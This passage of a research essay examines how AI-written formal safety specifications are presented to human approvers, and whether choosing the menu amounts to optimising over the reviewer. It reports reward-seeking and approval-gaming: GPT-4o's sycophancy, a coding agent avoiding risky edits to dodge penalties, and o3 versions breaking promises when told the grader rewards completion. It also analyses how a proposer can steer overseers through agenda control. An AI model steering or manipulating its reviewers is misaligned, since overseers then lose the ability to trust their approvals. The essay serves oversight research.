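# How the presentation of AI-written candidate specifications affects the people who approve them

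## How AI-written specifications reach a human reviewer

A formal specification is a precise, checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. Engineers have long written specifications by hand for aircraft controllers, medical devices and operating-system kernels so they can prove that the finished system behaves as required in every case the mathematics covers. Some AI safety researchers want to use the same method on powerful AI systems. Writing specifications for such systems is slow and difficult, so several proposals have AI write them and a human reviewer approve, reject or choose among them. Before the reviewer starts reading, an interface selects a few specifications from many, orders and describes them, and perhaps recommends one.

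### The guaranteed safe AI design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which an AI system's output must pass a formal check before it takes effect. The check has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate showing that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

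In an invented example, a warehouse robot must stop when a person enters its zone. The world model covers the robot's speed, brakes and sensors and the ways people might move. The specification sets how soon the robot must come to a complete stop, and the verifier checks the control software against that limit. This can work even if people are unpredictable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list things a person might do, without guessing which are likely, and that the verifier should then establish safety for each one.

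Formally, a specification is a function ψ that takes a policy π (the rule by which the AI system picks its actions) and a world model m, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. For the robot, ψ might be the probability of stopping in time, and the permissible range might begin at 0.99999. A guarantee can therefore be weaker than a proof that nothing ever goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer.

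The whole expression depends on m and ψ, and either can be wrong. Errors in the world model are the better understood problem. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model should then meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, this lower bound is about 0.90. A later defence of the design, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, acknowledges that the guarantees concern a model of the world and offers two remedies. The model can be deliberately loose, for instance by predicting only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees rather than its exact value. A monitor can also compare the running system with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious controller when they diverge.

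These remedies do little when the specification itself is wrong. If the approved limit is 2 seconds, a robot can take 1.9 seconds to stop, hit someone, and still meet its specification. The monitor reports nothing because the robot behaved as the model predicted, and the certificate remains valid.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in it requires the common elements to appear in the result. An automated test exposed the gap, and changing one logical symbol fixed it.

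Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Unlike a program, which can be checked against its specification, a specification can be checked only against what somebody had in mind.

### Eight ways to obtain a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources of a specification on a ladder, according to how much safety each would bring if it worked:

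- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges evaluates the system's safety.
- Level 2: a specification exists in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it.
- Level 3: people write specifications by hand for a few properties that a formal language can express fairly easily.
- Level 4: the specification is a logical formula at the top level, but neural networks tie some of its human concepts to physical states.
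- Level 5: AI writes the specification in parts that fit together, and people audit every part.
- Level 6: people write specifications by hand for comprehensive safety properties, which takes substantial effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything people might want, in all contexts.

Level 5 is the relevant level here because it is the only one defined as AI writing the specification and people checking it. Its rank above Levels 3 and 4 assumes that people check well, since the ranking assumes success at every level. How well people audit formal text has to be tested empirically. A reviewer could also find each clause of a long specification reasonable and still miss what the clauses permit together.

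Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to produce. They say AI systems could suggest new specifications, critique proposed ones, and generate cases in which two candidates differ. Candidates are alternative specifications that an AI system has written for the same purpose. A case that one candidate allows and another forbids is a distinguishing example. Such a case may be the easiest way for a reviewer who struggles with formulas to see what they are choosing between.

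There are several candidate specifications partly because the evidence about what a reviewer wants can fit more than one. Dalrymple and colleagues report that in reward learning, the attempt to infer what people want from data about them, most sources of data fail to single out one answer, even in unlimited quantity. When several candidates fit everything the reviewer has said and done so far, something other than that evidence has to decide among them.

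The choice also matters more when the system under control is capable. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A rule can match people's idea of harm well in ordinary circumstances but stop matching it when a strong optimiser works against the rule. A human driver with a 2-second limit would usually brake at once anyway, but a controller that maximises the number of shelves moved per hour may use the whole 2 seconds if doing so raises that number.

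### The plan as it now stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, has backed this line of work with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. In a February 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the agency still planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use world models, specifications and proofs to monitor other AI agents and keep their behaviour safe. One part of the programme was to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, and another was to test the result in areas such as energy, transport and healthcare.

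Within the year, ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of that plan, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund would soon be developed anyway.

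Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, published the revised plan in May 2026 as *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis. The plan moves the £18 million once earmarked for fine-tuning models to tooling, meaning the languages, databases and interfaces with which people and AI agents produce proofs. Ammann also considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects and cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Robots remain in the plan but come later, when the tools have matured.

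In 2025, ARIA wanted interfaces for eliciting specifications from diverse stakeholders, writing them with AI assistants and auditing them. Ammann keeps these aims and gives a more specific reason for them. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She says the interaction layer has to "surface the decisions humans need to make" and keep the rest of the work legible enough for thorough review.

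Her reasoning starts from the fact that proofs in formal verification are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, notes that verifying the seL4 microkernel, some 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. AI can now do much of the work of finding proofs, and nobody has to trust that AI, because a small program can mechanically check each step of the finished proof. No such program exists for checking the specification. ARIA acknowledges in the same call that verification removes bugs only relative to a specification, which may be incomplete. It is paying an independent team to attack each system for one week in every eight-week cycle.

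Attackers can find holes in a specification, but they help less when two coherent specifications balance safety and cost differently, because there is no bug to find. Ammann treats this balance as a choice about acceptable risk, which the people affected should inform and regard as legitimate. She funds separate work on how groups might deliberate over such choices.

The 2025 call measured the success of the new interfaces by user reviews from the programme's own research teams, who were to judge the features' relevance, usefulness and performance. That is a sensible way to buy software, but it would not show whether an interface had nudged reviewers towards one candidate, since they might still find it very useful.

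### Five steps from intent to approval

The proposals by Dalrymple and colleagues and by Ammann fit a five-step path from a wish to an approved specification, though neither prescribes a fixed procedure. The warehouse robot can serve as an example for each step.

1. **Informal intent.** Somebody states a wish in ordinary language: the robot must stop when a person enters its zone. The sentence leaves open how soon, and what counts as a person or as stopping. Lahiri shows how much room even a trivial request leaves. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can mean keeping one 2, or dropping both.

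2. **Candidate pool.** The AI system writes many specifications that fit the wish. All of them together form the candidate pool, including those that the reviewer never sees. Candidate A demands a stop within 0.5 seconds and causes 40 false stops a day, in which the robot halts although nobody is there. Candidate B allows 2 seconds and causes 5. The shorter limit leaves less time to confirm a doubtful sensor reading, so the robot has to brake on suspicion.

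3. **Selection rule.** Nobody can read hundreds of formulas, so some procedure cuts the pool down. It might draw candidates at random, keep those that differ most from one another, rank them by the AI system's own estimate of quality, or prefer those that reviewers have tended to accept.

4. **Menu.** The reviewer sees the surviving candidates with their order, their labels and perhaps a recommendation. The examples and critiques that accompany them belong to this step too.

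5. **Approval.** The reviewer picks a candidate, rejects them all or asks for more. The approved text goes to the verifier, and from then on every proof refers to it.

Presentation matters at the third and fourth steps. The third determines whether the reviewer sees candidate B at all, and the fourth determines how B looks beside A. The second step also matters, because the reviewer can't choose a candidate that the AI never wrote, but that limit comes from what the AI can think of and would exist under any interface.

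It is not always clear where a candidate's content ends and its presentation begins. The formula for A contains the number 0.5 but not the number of false stops. The world model predicts 40 of these a day, and the reviewer learns this only because the interface calculates and displays it. The interface could equally display how far the robot travels before it stands still, which at 2 metres per second is at most 1 metre under A and 4 metres under B. Both displays are accurate, but reviewers will probably lean towards B if they see only the false stops and towards A if they see only the distances.

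The proof checker offers no protection at this point, because it may be able to certify one controller against A and another against B. ARIA's publication rule offers some protection, since its cybersecurity teams must publish all specifications and proofs for third parties to inspect. An outsider who reads B can object to the 2 seconds, but can't tell from the text which alternatives the reviewer saw alongside it. Ammann's plans for the programme's database include keeping a record of abandoned branches and dead ends. An auditor could use that record to compare the menu with the pool, although the reviewer would still have chosen from the menu.

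### The vocabulary of arranged choices

In research on human choice, "choice architecture" means how somebody arranges and describes options, as distinct from what the options are. Every menu has a choice architecture, because one option has to be listed first.

A default is an option that is marked "recommended" or that takes effect unless the reviewer chooses another. If the screen opens with B already ticked, B is the default.

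A decoy is an option that few people would choose but that makes a similar, better option look more attractive. Suppose the menu also contained a candidate C, which demands a stop within 0.5 seconds and causes 60 false stops a day. C is plainly worse than A. C stops the robot sooner than B but causes more false stops, so neither of those two is plainly better. A reviewer who finds A and B hard to compare can still easily see that A is better than C, and may favor A for that reason.

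Framing means describing the same option in different words or formats. For example, in a warehouse that runs around the clock, "forty false stops a day" and "one false stop every 36 minutes" describe the same rate, but they may feel different to someone who runs the floor.

Steering is any shift in the reviewer's choice that the menu causes, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a selection rule that sorts candidates alphabetically can steer reviewers if they favour whichever comes first.

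A human model is information inside an AI system that lets it predict what people will believe, prefer or approve. The set of possible movements in the robot's world model covers only where a person might walk, which doesn't help predict what a reviewer will approve. The helpful tools that advocates of guaranteed safe AI want can require more information about people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an assistant that shows people counterexamples to their draft specifications, and suggests choosing them by "predicted surprise for the human". Surprising cases are a reasonable place to look for mistakes, but a program can predict surprise only if it somehow represents what the reviewer expects.

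A system with such a representation could also use it to choose the menu. Choosing a menu for its predicted effect on the reviewer's choice is optimising over the reviewer. This can happen without any wish to deceive, for example when developers tune a selection rule to raise the share of menus that end in approval. Some safety designs keep human models out of AI systems because a system that can predict approval may learn to produce it. How far do the selection, order, defaults and wording of AI-written candidates steer the people who approve them? Does making those decisions amount to optimising over the reviewer, and so reintroduce the human model through the interface?

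## Whether choosing what to show brings back a model of the reviewer

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued against human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wanted more work on advanced AI systems that know little about people, and they listed systems with clear formal specifications as one approach that could work without human models. An AI system that needs a model of the reviewer to choose which specifications to display loses some or all of that advantage.

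### Why approval can lose its value as evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it. Approval is one of those procedures. It depends on what looks good to someone with limited time and information, so it is sometimes mistaken, and a system that pursues approval benefits from those mistakes.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a city that uses an advanced AI system to design its mass transit network. The operators aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from an imaginary city, and then on stranger data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the operators' next step should depend partly on whether the system models humans. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably looks good because it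 is good. But a system that models humans may produce a design that merely suits the people judging it, and they can check it only with the same judgement that the system has modelled.

Suppose, for illustration, that one design in ten is good and the operators approve nine in ten of the good designs. If bad designs fool them one time in ten, half of the designs they approve are good (0.09 out of 0.18). If the system knows the operators well enough that its bad designs fool them six times in ten, only one in seven of the approved designs is good (0.09 out of 0.63). In the second case, approval by the same operators is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

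Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. The auditor learns most from an audit when the system's output carries little information about how the auditor judges. They compare an audit to an exam, which measures knowledge fairly well, but less well if the student studied past exams instead of the subject.

Removing the human model doesn't solve the whole problem. When operators reject a flawed design, they debug the system and run it again, and after enough rounds the version they accept may be one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They worry more about in-loop optimisation, in which the system fits each output to the judgement it predicts the operators will make, because it is stronger and happens more often. Operators might reject ten versions in a year, whereas a system could score ten thousand drafts against its model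 of the operators before showing them one.

OpenAI had a related failure in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, a small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Because OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to test it, the test was poorly suited to revealing a fault in the training signal.

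A reviewer who approves a specification is also an auditor, and often the last one, since the proof checker takes the specification as given.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to menus of specifications, the case against human models becomes the following argument.

1. Somebody or something must select a menu, because the reviewer can't read the whole candidate pool.
2. The selection affects what the reviewer approves.
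3. A system that selects for approval optimises over the reviewer.
4. A system can't optimise over the reviewer well without a human model.

If choosing what to show requires a model of the reviewer, then any design in which AI writes specifications for people to approve contains such a model, even if its designers meant to leave one out.

Selecting what to show is hard to avoid. The reviewer could see every candidate in a small pool, but the candidates would still appear in some order. The robot's designers could also replace the menu with a slider that lets the reviewer set any stopping time between 0.5 and 2 seconds, but somebody would have to choose the slider's range and starting position. A slider also fails when candidates differ in structure, for instance in whether a hand reaching into the zone counts as a person.

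Choosing which candidates to show also affects approval, because a reviewer can't approve a candidate that never appears. Measuring how much order, labels and defaults affect the choice among the candidates shown requires experiments.

The argument has a gap between its second and third premises. A rule for choosing what to show can affect approval even if it doesn't choose things for that purpose. The conclusion follows only if every selection rule selects for approval, and the premises don't establish that. The argument does hold for systems that select for approval, so whether it holds for a particular system depends on that system's rule.

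The fourth premise holds if "human model" broadly means any information that lets a system predict approval. For example, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept the suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p exceeds 0.25.

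Cursor did not build a separate predictor of acceptance. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model learned to estimate the probability of acceptance, p, internally, which is plausible because it needs such an estimate to earn the reward reliably. Training can therefore produce a model of the reviewer even if nobody set out to build one.

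The model of the reviewer can also be very simple. A table with two numbers, the shares of strict and of lenient specifications that reviewers approved last month, would be enough to favour one kind over the other. Kumar and Garrabrant fear a psychological model good enough to predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. The table is also a model of humans, but it can do much less harm.

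### Steering without optimising

One way to tell steering from optimising over the reviewer is to imagine that reviewers reacted differently to the same menus. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as, roughly, systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world. Suppose reviewers who used to favour the first candidate on a list came to favour the last. A rule that optimises over them would start putting different candidates last once it had the new data. A rule that only steers would keep producing the same menus, even though they would now push reviewers towards different candidates.

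The imagined change has to be in how reviewers react to the presentation. If the warehouse manager asks for a stricter robot, any useful system should change the menu, and that is not evidence that the system is optimising over the manager.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) formalize the distinction in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. In their cause-and-effect diagram, the system has an incentive to control some part of the world if a chain of arrows runs from the system's action, through that part, to its reward. When the reward is approval, the chain runs from the menu, through the reviewer's opinion, to that approval. When the reward is a score computed from the formula and the world model, the menu still influences the reviewer's opinion, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the score.

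Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. Their example is people's political beliefs, and a reviewer's judgement of acceptable risk seems to qualify too. Removing a system's incentive to control something delicate makes the system safe only if that thing is also stable, meaning that influencing it without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

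Whether reviewers are that sturdy is an open question, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system without the incentive may still affect the delicate part systematically. If reviewers usually take the first candidate and a sorting bug puts the loosest limit first, they will approve loose limits just as they would if a system had planned that order. Steering can therefore be as harmful as optimising in a given case. But a rule that only steers doesn't search for the reviewer's weak spots, so it won't find a new one when somebody fixes the old one.

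Farquhar and colleagues also propose a way to train a system without the dangerous incentive. The training computes the reward for an action a as if the delicate part, here the reviewer's mind, were in the state that some default action ā would have produced. For menus, ā could be showing a randomly ordered list. But a menu affects the approved specification only through the reviewer's mind, so under this method every menu earns the same reward for the specification that results, and the designers have to find some other basis for choosing a menu. The calculation also requires an estimate of what the reviewer would have thought after seeing the random list, which is itself a small human model.

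### Four rules for one robot

The warehouse robot's pool so far contains candidates A (stops within 0.5 seconds, 40 false stops a day), B (2 seconds, 5 false stops) and C (0.5 seconds, 60 false stops). This example adds candidate D (1 second, 15 false stops) and assumes the menu has room for two.

**Random or solver-based selection.** The system could draw two candidates at random, or it could use a solver to merge formulas that mean the same thing, discard any that contradict themselves, and keep two that differ on at least one example. Neither procedure uses information about the reviewer, but a model of people may still have shaped the pool. If the AI system that wrote the candidates has learned that managers dislike false stops, 90 of its 100 candidates may be variants of B, and two drawn at random will then both be variants of B about 81% of the time. Merging helps only where the variants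 are exactly equivalent.

The system could choose what to show by merit on the task, scoring each candidate by its predicted consequences. Suppose it gives 1 penalty point for every daily false stop and 2 for every tenth of a second of delay. D then gets 35 points, B 45, A 50 and C 70, so the menu shows D and B. If a tenth of a second gets 4 points instead, D gets 55, A 60, C 80 and B 85, so the menu shows D and A. The weights reflect people's judgement about how much delay matters compared with interruptions. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. But a weight of 2 or 4 contains no information about whether the reviewer favours the top of the list, so the rule can't exploit that habit.

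**Predicted or past approval.** If managers have approved 70% of candidates with fewer than ten false stops and 30% of the rest, choosing candidates by approval fills the menu with B and its near copies. The selection step then depends on a model of the reviewer, which determines what is shown. This rule may still produce good menus, since people often approve things for good reasons, but it will also favour a candidate that managers approve because they have misread it.

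The people who build the interface may know that readers favour the first item, and write a fixed rule that puts the shortest stopping time first. The running system can follow this rule without any information about reviewers. The designers, however, used their own model of the reviewer to choose the menu for its predicted effect, so they did optimise over the reviewer, but only once, when they designed the system. An outsider can read the rule and object to it. Designers can also use the same knowledge to reduce steering, for instance by shuffling the order for each reviewer.

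That fixed rule stays in the outer loop only while people change it slowly. If a team tests two hundred layouts and keeps whichever earns the most approvals, its selection process responds to reviewers, even if no program in it predicts anything. This cycle can be short. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocomplete model and collect the reactions for the next round of training.

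### How merit turns into approval

The merit rule needs weights, and often nobody knows what they should be. One solution is to estimate them from the specifications that reviewers have accepted. The score then estimates the probability of approval, even if it is still labelled "quality". If reviewers accepted some candidates because those candidates appeared first or had a reassuring description, the weights will reflect those reasons too.

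Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, describe this step openly for Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. They note that a model of programmers' preferences built from acceptance records would be equivalent to an estimate of the probability that a programmer accepts a suggestion. They trained their predictor on some 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers, and used it mainly to decide when to hide suggestions. On past data, it could have hidden about a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected roughly 95% of those. That seems a sensible use, since it saves people from reading suggestions they don't want.

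Mozannar and colleagues then tested what would happen if predicted acceptance also decided which suggestion to show. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible length, and had a version of the predictor choose among the pieces. Ideally it would choose the complete solution. When the prompt already contained one to three lines of the solution, the top choice for more than 60 problems fell within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token, the smallest unit of text the model handles. A fragment is more likely to be right than a whole solution because it contains less that could be wrong. Part of the bias toward short pieces may come from Copilot, which supplied all the training data and may have tended to make short suggestions.

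Specifications could drift the same way. A short, vague candidate gives a reviewer little to object to, and nothing in its text indicates which requirements it leaves out. Lahiri's empty-list example shows that even experts can miss such an omission.

Personalising a system's predictions of approval can also make them more accurate. Mozannar and colleagues found that their predictor improved slightly but significantly when it knew which programmer was using it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that many of its models' errors were due to personal preference, and recommends personalisation as the easiest improvement still available, perhaps using data on what programmers do elsewhere in the editor. Personalisation is a convenience in autocomplete, but in a review of specifications the system would be learning how to get a particular auditor to agree.

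Learning from people's reactions can also produce tactics that nobody intended. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on how users respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. They argue that it is harder for an agent to fool real users than to game a simulated benchmark, since users are trying to get something done and will complain when it fails. That is a fair point about code, where many failures show up quickly, but a manager who approves the 2-second limit may not learn of a problem until the robot hits someone years later.

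Designers can slow this drift by estimating the weights from data other than approvals, such as accident records or the results of attacks on earlier systems. These data are scarcer than approvals and arrive later, so designers will still be tempted to use approvals.

### How much isolation guaranteed safe AI allows

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in many cases the world model will have to include human behaviour, so they don't ask for a design free of all information about people. But they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they say such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They therefore use a bare list of possible behaviours, a technique they call nondeterminism.

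Even such a list needs limits, because no robot could avoid someone who moves infinitely fast. The world model might set a limit of 8 metres per second on how fast anyone in the warehouse runs. This limit describes human bodies and doesn't help a system predict what a reviewer will sign.

A human model could also enter through the specification itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification might refer to how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. A world model that can predict this has to represent human judgement, which is much closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid.

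Designers can isolate the prover more completely than any other part. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and adds facts to a library. It would train only on mathematics and computer science and never learn to communicate with people about anything else. The researchers expect this ignorance of the outside world to limit its potential for seeking power.

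That isolation can't extend to the system that writes the candidates. To turn "the robot must stop when a person enters its zone" into formulas, that system has to model what people usually mean by such sentences. Kumar and Garrabrant list this among the main difficulties of their own position because they see no clear way to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling humans.

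Designers could still split the work between two systems. One, with all the knowledge of people it needs, would read the request and write the pool. A small separate program would then choose and order the menu, with access to the formulas and the world model but not to the conversation or the reviewer's history. The separation would be incomplete in two ways. The writer can influence the menu through what it puts in the pool, as with the 90 variants of B, and explaining the formulas in ordinary language requires a system with knowledge of how people read. Fixed templates could do some of the explaining, but the explanations would be clumsier.

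The designers could also treat the reviewer as nondeterministic, assuming that they might choose anything on the menu, and admit only candidates that meet a minimum standard, such as the robot never travelling more than 2 metres after a person enters. At 2 metres per second, that standard admits A and D and excludes B. The designers would not need to predict the reviewer's choice, because every choice would be tolerable. Reviewers could still be steered between A and D, though with less at stake, and somebody would have to set the minimum without the help of a menu.

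### Shah's case for keeping human models

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with the main argument of the 2019 case and later debated it with Garrabrant. He argued that people want very few of the things an AI system could do, and that each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities. The most useful systems will therefore be those that gather and correctly interpret the most bits. Such systems will understand people well even if no one gave them an explicit human model, so he concluded that a ban on human models limits how useful a system can be. He allowed that tools with formal specifications might be an exception but expected the same limit to apply to them.

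This argument is persuasive for the system that writes the pool, but less so for the selection step, because a reviewer can supply the missing bits by choosing. Picking one candidate out of eight provides three bits, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one specification among 1,024. The system can ask these questions without predicting the answers. But answering them takes the reviewer's time, and a system that predicted the answers could ask fewer, so Shah's point still applies to how much time the reviewer spends.

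His other objection is that a strict ban on human models would rule out a promising form of oversight, in which people give feedback on how an AI system reasons as well as on its results. Feedback on reasoning may make systems much safer, but it also gives them a good deal of information about people. For specifications, such feedback might be a reviewer's comment that the system keeps ignoring maintenance staff, and most designers would want to keep that comment.

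By the time of their 2021 debate, Garrabrant had changed his main reason. He thought overseers might one day be able to tell a system that reasons about physics from one that reasons about people, but he saw little hope of telling whether a system models people for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them. On this view, the safest line is between modelling people and not modelling them at all. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also thought that how much a system models people depends far more on its task than on the source of its training feedback, with physics involving the least modelling and sales or marketing the most.

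By that measure, the parts of a specification tool differ widely. Proving a theorem about a robot's brakes is close to physics, while getting a busy manager to approve a document is close to sales. Garrabrant's strict line would be most useful at the approval step, and it is practical there because a program can order a list without knowing anything about its reader.

### Human models that are already there

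Most AI systems that might now be used to write specifications are language models, which learn from vast amounts of human text. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant thought that such training was more likely to produce human models than training in an artificial environment. Since these systems already have a human model, the useful question is whether the selection step uses it.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) located such a model inside each of three small language models. They compressed each language model's internal estimate of its user, covering 13 attributes such as education and trust in AI, into 128 numbers that they could read, alter and write back. In Llama-3.1-8B, writing in a new value changed the model's answers about the targeted attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. These edits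 were imprecise, and answers about other attributes changed 37% of the time.

When Holmov and colleagues changed a model's estimate of the user's intent, its tendency to refuse a harmful request also changed, although the request stayed the same. A language model that picks specifications may therefore pick different ones for a user it takes to be an engineer than for one it takes to be a floor manager. That could be harmless or even helpful, for instance if the manager gets candidates with a clearer structure. Estimating someone's education is also very different from predicting what they will approve.

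A test from Apollo Research and OpenAI comes closer to detecting optimisation for approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers made two copies of a version and trained each on a different set of invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

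A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. This shows that over the course of training, a model's information about its grader can go from having a modest effect on its behavior to largely determining it. The grader here was a program, so the result doesn't show that models treat human reviewers the same way.

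Højmark and colleagues had reasons not to rely on the model's written reasoning. A model can act on information about the grader without mentioning it, and a capable model may recognise an openly stated preference as a test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had identified a related obstacle. Formal definitions of intent refer to a system's goals and its picture of the world, and both are hard to inspect in language models. Changing what the model has learned and observing its behaviour avoids part of that difficulty.

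Developers could run the same experiment on a system that builds menus. They would train one copy on documents reporting that reviewers usually approve the first candidate listed, and another on documents reporting that they usually approve the last. Both copies would receive the same pool and the same instruction to rank candidates by merit. If each copy moved its own preferred specification to the position it had learned reviewers favour, the selection step would be using its human model to win approval. The documents should describe a habit unrelated to understanding, such as favouring a position. If they reported that reviewers approve short formulas, a system that chose short formulas might only be trying to make itself clear.

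## How much a menu can change the outcome in formal models

Economists and political scientists have modeled similar problems in older settings, such as a school board that puts a budget to the voters or a prosecutor who decides what evidence to gather. In these models, a proposer with its own goal controls what a second party sees, and it gets much of what it wants even though the second party reads everything and reasons correctly. A system that uses its knowledge of the reviewer to build menus might therefore gain a lot by it, even if an attentive reviewer can refuse bad candidates.

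### One candidate, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law. The officials know what the voters want and aim for the largest budget that can pass. Voters can choose only between the proposal and the fallback, even if they would prefer a different budget.

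Suppose the warehouse robot currently has to stop within 0.2 seconds, which causes constant false stops. The reviewer's ideal limit is 1.0 second, while the proposer wants 2.0, perhaps because it earns money for every shelf the robot moves. If the reviewer's preferences are symmetric, so that a limit 0.3 seconds too long is as bad as one 0.3 seconds too short, the reviewer will accept anything up to 1.8 seconds, which is as far from the ideal as the current limit (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people accept when indifferent). The proposer therefore offers 1.8 seconds and the reviewer accepts, ending up no better off than before despite understanding the candidate perfectly and being free to refuse it.

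The proposer's power depends on how bad the fallback is. If the current limit were 0.6 seconds, the proposer could get only 1.4 seconds. Romer and Rosenthal used this logic to criticise zero-base budgeting, in which a programme's budget drops to zero unless legislators renew it. The rule is meant to cut spending, but legislators may approve a very large budget if the alternative is to lose a programme they value. A reviewer of specifications is in a similar position if rejecting every candidate means the warehouse gets no robots.

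Now suppose the menu also contains a rival candidate with a limit of 1.2 seconds. It is 0.2 seconds from the reviewer's ideal, so the reviewer will turn down anything longer, and 1.2 becomes the most the proposer can get. That is 0.6 seconds less than without the rival, or up to 1.2 metres of travel at 2 metres per second. A rival lowers the outcome in this way if it is closer to the reviewer's ideal than the fallback is.

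However, the rival has to come from someone other than the proposer, which could otherwise fill the whole menu with offers of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 seconds. The interface could add n candidates drawn at random. If their limits are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.8 seconds, and the proposer then makes the offer it prefers among those that would still be accepted, the average outcome is 1.0 + 0.8/(n + 1) seconds, or 1.4 with one random rival, 1.2 with three and 1.1 with seven. Random rivals help much less if the pool is lopsided, as in the earlier example where 90 of 100 candidates were variants of the 2-second candidate B.

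Repeated proposals don't give the proposer more power over a single consistent reviewer, who will replace an approved limit only with one at least as good. Committees are more vulnerable, because a different majority can form in each round. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that an agenda setter who adapts each proposal to the current default can gain dictatorial power over a group, under a condition that collective choices widely satisfy.

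### What the proposer has to know

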